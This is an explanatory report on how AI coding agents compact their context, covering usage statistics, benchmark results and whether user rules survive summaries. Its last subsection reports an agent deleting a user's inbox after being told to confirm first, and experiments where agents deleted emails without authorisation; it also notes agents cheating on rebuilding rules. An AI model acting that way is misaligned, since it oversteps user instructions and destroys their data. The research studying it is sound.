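Anthropic recommends keeping a few recent screenshots beside the summary after compaction so that the agent can see where it is. If the developer's program adds them back during a pause in threshold compaction, Anthropic requires that, on the newest models, the program remove the earlier thinking from the reinserted turns. The confirmation page from step 12 would be too old to be one of these screenshots. If the agent needs the number from that page later, the number has to be in the summary, in a note, or in a message that the developer adds back.

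## How often agents compact and what the studies find it does

Most coding sessions end before the agent compacts. When an agent does compact, strong models usually complete benchmark tasks about as well as before, but their summaries often leave out some of the user's rules. The evidence comes from usage logs, benchmarks, a mathematical paper and a few controlled memory tests, which measure different things.

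### One session in ten

The best figures on frequency come from *TraceLab*, which covers 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The sessions come from the research group's own daily work, so they may not represent how other people use these agents. At least half of the sessions contained only one user request.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
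| Sessions | 2,676 | 1,589 |
| Model calls per session | 52 | 136 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| Average number of compactions in those sessions | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Compactions per 10,000 model calls | 20 | 57 |
| Compactions in the middle of the agent's work | 63% | 92% |

The figures per model call can be calculated from the study's totals. Across the two programs, 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each.

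The researchers inferred compactions from the size of successive requests. They counted one when the input had reached at least 75% of the session's maximum, shrank by at least 64,000 tokens in one step, and stayed below 75% of its earlier size for the next three steps. This test can't distinguish a summary from a large clearing. In the sample session, Claude Code's idle clearing would cut the context from 167,000 to 47,000 tokens and count as a compaction, even though no model wrote a summary. The test also misses small compactions, such as a manual one at 60,000 tokens.

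*TraceLab* links the higher rate in Codex to its shorter context windows. Longer sessions also contribute, since Codex compacted about seven times as often per session but less than three times as often per model call. The figures therefore don't show that Codex would compact more often given the same context window and session length, and they don't measure which program's summaries are better.

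Most compactions happened while the agent was working through a task rather than right after the user sent a message, so the user may not be there to steer the summary.

Busch and colleagues ran the same sessions of 101 to 115 user turns with Claude Opus 5.5 under several settings. How often the agent compacted varied with the settings. Claude Code never compacted at its default window, and the context grew to as much as 277,000 tokens. With a 200,000-token window, it compacted once per session, at about 168,000 tokens, close to the 167,000 predicted by the leaked formula. In CTXAgent, the researchers' own harness, the model could choose when to compact and did so three or four times.

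### Does the agent still finish the task?

Salle and colleagues tested different compaction thresholds on PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of machine learning papers. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later.

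The number of compactions alone doesn't explain this difference. GPT-5.4 didn't get worse after 16 or more compactions in a run, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex declined after about eight. Newer models may write better summaries, or their training may have included more practice at continuing from a summary.

No method beat an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model, and some cheaper methods did worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.18 instead of 0.38 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 instead of 0.59, while Opus 4.6's score changed by less than the margin of error. Removing the model's reasoning before the summary also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 but didn't hurt the other two models' scores. A compaction method that works for one model therefore may not work for another.

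These results cover only three papers, with two runs per setting. Salle and colleagues also call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk, as with events C and G in the sample session.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports much less favourable results. It starts from tasks that an agent reliably solves, has a model compact the accumulated context to 10% of its length, and lets the agent continue. After compaction, the agents solved an average of 56.7% of the tasks, with a range of 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model wrote the compacted text. The tasks cover coding, web search and office work.

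A limit of 10% seems realistic, since the summary in Anthropic's simulated Claude Code session is 12% as long as the conversation it replaces. But *CompAct-Bench* selects tasks the agent could already solve, so almost any change in the results is a loss. On PaperBench, an agent can make up for lost information over several hours of further work. The two benchmarks' results therefore don't contradict each other, and neither benchmark measures how likely compaction is to spoil an ordinary user's task.

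In older figures from September 2025, Anthropic reported 84% fewer tokens, in addition to the gains of 29% from clearing and 39% with the memory tool described in the section on memory files. Anthropic didn't publish the tasks, the underlying scores or the variation between runs, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the 29% gain came from a few more solved tasks or many. Salle and colleagues combined a similar clearing rule with summaries, and the combination scored about the same on PaperBench as summaries alone.

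### Dropping text instead of rewriting it

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, propose a method that never asks a model for a summary. When the context reaches a limit, fixed rules shorten it:

- The system prompt, the first user message and the most recent turns stay unchanged.
- Tool results of up to 500 characters stay, and longer ones go.
- Each older tool call shrinks to a signature of up to 150 characters, such as the tool's name and the file.
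- The model's older reasoning keeps its first 300 characters.

At the next compaction, the harness throws away the earlier shortened block and applies the rules only to what has happened since. If C is the shortened block and L the new part of the session:

context before compaction t = Cₜ₋₁ + Lₜ

context after compaction t = Cₜ, made from Lₜ alone

The method therefore never shortens text it has already shortened, but most details disappear after two compactions. Those details can affect later work only through what the agent did while it could still see them.

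In the sample session, this method preserves event E better than most summaries do. A short command that deletes a directory would fit in the signature, so the agent could still see it after the first compaction, though not after the second. Event A always stays because it is the first user message. Event B, the rule about pushing, is less safe. According to the paper, user directives survive in full for two windows, but its printed algorithm has no rule for keeping user messages after the first one. Either way, event B would be gone after the second compaction unless the user had included it in the opening request. The benchmarks don't test for this weakness because their rules come with the task.

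The main comparison uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The table shows the results for the model Kimi K2.6 and the average cost per task.

| Context limit | Dropping text | Model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 61.4% solved, $0.24 | 58.4% solved, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 61.4% solved, $0.19 | 55.5% solved, $0.26 |
| 8,000 tokens | 50.0% solved, $0.25 | 43.0% solved, $0.60 |

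Without compaction, the model solved 59.2% of tasks at a cost of $0.40 per task. The method's lead over the full context is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the agent did equally well for about half the money. The method's lead over summaries is much clearer at 16,000 tokens.

The saving comes from shorter requests. For another model, GLM 5.1, reading the cached history made up 78% of the bill without compaction. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, that cost fell from $0.427 to $0.087 per task. Reprocessing the shortened context and taking extra steps added about $0.06, so the total fell by 51%. Busch and colleagues cite this as a saving over Claude Code's automatic compaction, but the baseline in the cost breakdown is no compaction.

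Nguyen and colleagues also compared their method directly with Claude Code's own compaction, at an average peak context of about 45,000 tokens. GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with their method and 71.0% with Claude Code's. Claude Code normally compacts at 167,000 tokens or more, so this result applies to a far smaller context than most of its users have.

On longer tasks, dropping text has almost no advantage over summarising it. In KernelBench, the agent spent up to 400 steps speeding up programs for graphics processors. Dropping text led to a 3.58-fold speedup at $8.32 per problem, while summarising led to a 3.47-fold speedup at $8.10. Clearing old tool results before summarising raised the cost to $12.84, because each clearing invalidated part of the prompt cache. Claude Code may avoid much of this extra cost, since it can have Anthropic's server delete results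 from a warm cache.

### When a summary is mostly right

Another reason Nguyen and colleagues prefer exact fragments is that when a summary is mostly right, the model proceeds as if it had all the information and doesn't return to the files or documentation. An obvious gap would make it look again. If the summary in the sample session correctly described two functions in a payment file but omitted a third that depends on them, the agent might edit the first two without opening the file. If it had only the command that opened the file, it would probably read the file again and find the third function.

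This explanation is plausible and consistent with the Terminal-Bench results, but they don't prove it. The two methods also differ in what they keep from recent turns and how they treat older compactions, and either of these differences could also explain the higher scores.

In one test by Salle and colleagues, the harness saved the full history to a file and put the file's location in the summary. The two models with million-token windows did not clearly benefit, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents could have looked up anything missing from the summary, but they may not have known they needed to. The scores don't show how often they opened the file.

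### When the model chooses the moment

In CTXAgent, the model has one tool that replaces earlier work with a handoff summary and another that replaces single tool results with short notes. In one paragraph of guidance, the model is instructed to use the summary tool at the end of a task, to preserve the user's facts and standing instructions, and not to rewrite the history after every step, since that wastes the prompt cache. Busch and colleagues gave seven models the same guidance and ran each with and without the tools.

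| Model | Handoff summaries in three sessions | Change in cost | Scientific coding steps passed, with and without the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | −43% | 77 and 80 of 80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | −31% | 71 and 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | −48% | 71 and 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | +2% | 70 and 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | −16% | 65 and 73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | −1% | 50 and 49 |
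| Muse Wonder | 0 | +20% | 53 and 56 |

Opus 5.5 handled compaction best. It compacted between exercises, usually with about 70,000 tokens in its context, and wrote handoffs of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. In a harder set of sessions, it passed 39 of 51 tasks with the tools and 35 without them. Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never wrote a handoff in the sessions in the table. They only removed individual results, which saved little context and invalidated parts of the cache.

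How much money compaction saves also depends on the price of cached text. Astra and Fable both kept their contexts small, but cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price for Astra and a fortieth for Fable. Fable therefore had much less to save by shortening its history.

Letting the model decide when to compact isn't always cheaper than using a threshold. Opus 5.5 cost 34% less in CTXAgent than in Claude Code with a 200,000-token window. Sol cost 16% more in CTXAgent than in Codex, because it compacted about eight times per session and wrote long handoffs. In one 212-turn session, Sol cost $26.29 in CTXAgent and $12.14 in Codex.

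Each model was run for only three sessions per setting, and the differences in task success between CTXAgent and Claude Code weren't statistically significant. CTXAgent's cost advantage with Opus is more reliable, since every CTXAgent session in that comparison was cheaper than every Claude Code session.

### What a short text can't hold

Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a communication problem. Alice, the summariser, sees the whole history and sends one message of limited length to Bob, the agent after compaction. Bob then has to answer a question Alice couldn't foresee, using only her message. The researchers prove that the minimum summary length, mentioned in connection with Gemini CLI, is exactly the length of the shortest message Alice could send.

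This lets the authors apply known results to compaction. In their example, an agent has recorded which outside packages a project uses, and the user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. If the list could contain any package, the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. For N packages out of U possible ones, this takes at least

N × log₂(U ÷ N) bits.

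With 300 packages and 2³² possible names, the minimum is about 7,100 bits, or less than one kilobyte, which fits in a summary. The limit becomes a serious problem only when the agent needs exact answers about very long lists.

The proof covers a single compaction and a question that doesn't depend on the wording of the summary. It is based only on the amount of information and doesn't establish whether a language model could write or read such a compact text. The minimum length holds despite these limits, and later compactions can only lose more information.

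One study tested Anthropic's compaction endpoint on a list of 15,000 items. The endpoint was told in advance that the only questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to random guessing. A control experiment traced the errors to information lost in the compaction.

The paper compares this with a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set compactly and sometimes wrongly reports that an item belongs to it. At an error rate of 1%, a Bloom filter for 15,000 items needs about 1.44 × 15,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 143,500 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A filter of the same size as the endpoint's summary made far fewer errors. However, the paper leaves open whether a model could use a Bloom filter placed in its context. The test shows how far a deployed summariser was from the theoretical optimum, but few coding tasks require an agent to remember 15,000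 unrelated items.

"Did you delete this directory?" is the same kind of question. The sample session contains only one deletion, which the summary could record in one line. If the agent can't answer after compaction, the model left that line out even though there was room for it.

### Whether the user's rules survive

An agent can score well on a task even after compaction has removed its rules, so researchers have tested separately whether rules survive. *Lost in Context Compaction* inserted 15 rules into long conversations, research sessions and tool-using sessions. The standard test put one rule in the first user message, followed by about 100,000 tokens of other material. A model then compacted the session, and another model checked whether the compacted version still contained the rule. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

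In the tool-using sessions, retention reached roughly 90% with about 10,000 tokens of material. Most compactors kept a rule more often if it appeared near the end. Marking a rule as an important constraint also helped, but even with the best wording, compactors kept fewer than 40% of the rules in the tool-using sessions. Rules about how the agent should work were kept least often.

In the research and tool-using sessions, the share of rules that models kept was 14.5 percentage points higher with Pi's prompt, which has a section for constraints, than with a prompt from Anthropic. In ordinary chats, Pi's prompt did slightly worse.

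The study then used a small model to read each user message, copy any rules into a list, and add the list after the summary. At least 90% of the rules survived in all three settings, and the agents chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of the test questions, up from about 54%. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% is little better than chance. Codex gets a similar benefit more simply when it keeps the user's recent messages word for word.

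Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction in agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarisation prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

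Some agents broke these rules, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they began to cheat. An agent that is already cheating may also be less likely to repeat the rules in its summary.

The same researchers examined 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second model that checked the results. The summaries lost only 6.2% of what users had said about the product, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions to leave something alone.

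Event B contains one of each: ask before pushing, and don't touch the migrations folder. If these average rates applied to the sample session and the two losses were independent, both halves of event B would survive one compaction in about 40% of cases:

0.641 × 0.632 ≈ 0.41

This is only a rough illustration, because a single message may well survive or disappear as a whole. Still, it shows that the overall 81% is too optimistic for this kind of rule.

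### Why the retention figures differ

Busch and colleagues found almost no forgetting after compaction. They planted facts in the conversation, had the agent print values from files, and then deleted the files. The harnesses they compared preserved all but one of these facts and values, often across several compactions. The 17% figure comes from a test that required something different of the agents, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

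| Test | What had to survive | Which models wrote the summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted rules | One rule in the first message | Mostly small or open models | 17% on average |
| *Lost in Context Compaction*, natural rules | 126 constraints from real bug reports | The same kinds of models | At most 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues, program rebuilding | Three rules against cheating | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 69% after one compaction, 36% after ten |
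| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 user constraints | Models in Claude Code | 81% after one compaction |
| Busch and colleagues | Planted facts and printed values | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | All but one |

Stronger models probably account for part of the difference. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in *Lost in Context Compaction*, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. The test material also matters. For its chats and tool-using sessions, that study joined several conversations on similar topics to reach 100,000 tokens, so the summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as obsolete. But the study's natural rules came from unbroken coding sessions, and most of those rules disappeared too.

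The type of rule may matter even more. Busch and colleagues asked agents to end every reply with a certain reference. Each correct reply repeats the rule's content, so the agent keeps seeing fresh examples of it until compaction. In the sessions of 101 to 115 turns, the agents followed these rules in every reply. In Event B, the agent doesn't need the rule until it is about to push, so its earlier replies contain no examples of it.

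Both studies that compared types of rules found that instructions about how to work were among the easiest to lose. Only Salle and colleagues found that losses grew over repeated compactions. The facts that Busch and colleagues planted survived several compactions almost without loss. The percentages from these studies can't be averaged or used to rank Claude Code and Codex, because the studies used different models, rules and session lengths.

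The studies provide much less evidence on whether agents remember their past actions. In their harder sessions, Busch and colleagues asked the agent to name functions it had written earlier, and the agents in CTXAgent answered correctly from memory. None of these studies tests whether an agent remembers deleting something. A function name is easier to remember than a deletion because later code may use the name.

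### The inbox that an agent emptied

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. Business Insider reported the incident on 23 February. *Lost in Context Compaction* started from this case and tested, in a controlled experiment, whether compaction can lead to such deletions.

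In 100 sessions, an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b had to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not act until the user told it to. When its context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context with Pi's prompt. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents in 30 of the 100 sessions did afterwards. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%), and in two of the 25 where it kept the rule (8%). In one of the sessions with deletions, the summary also misstated the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which the user had never requested.

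When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The agents had tools only for listing, reading and deleting emails, so they couldn't save the rule to a file, which OpenClaw's saving turn allows.

The experiment makes compaction a credible explanation for an incident like Yue's, but it can't establish what happened on her computer. Her account is good evidence that an agent can delete emails after a user has asked it to confirm first, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To confirm the cause, somebody would have to check whether the rule was missing from the text the model received just before the first deletion. Even then, the 13 sessions with a repeated rule show that an agent can break an instruction it has just read. A harness that required approval for each deletion would have stopped the agent whether or not the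 rule was missing.
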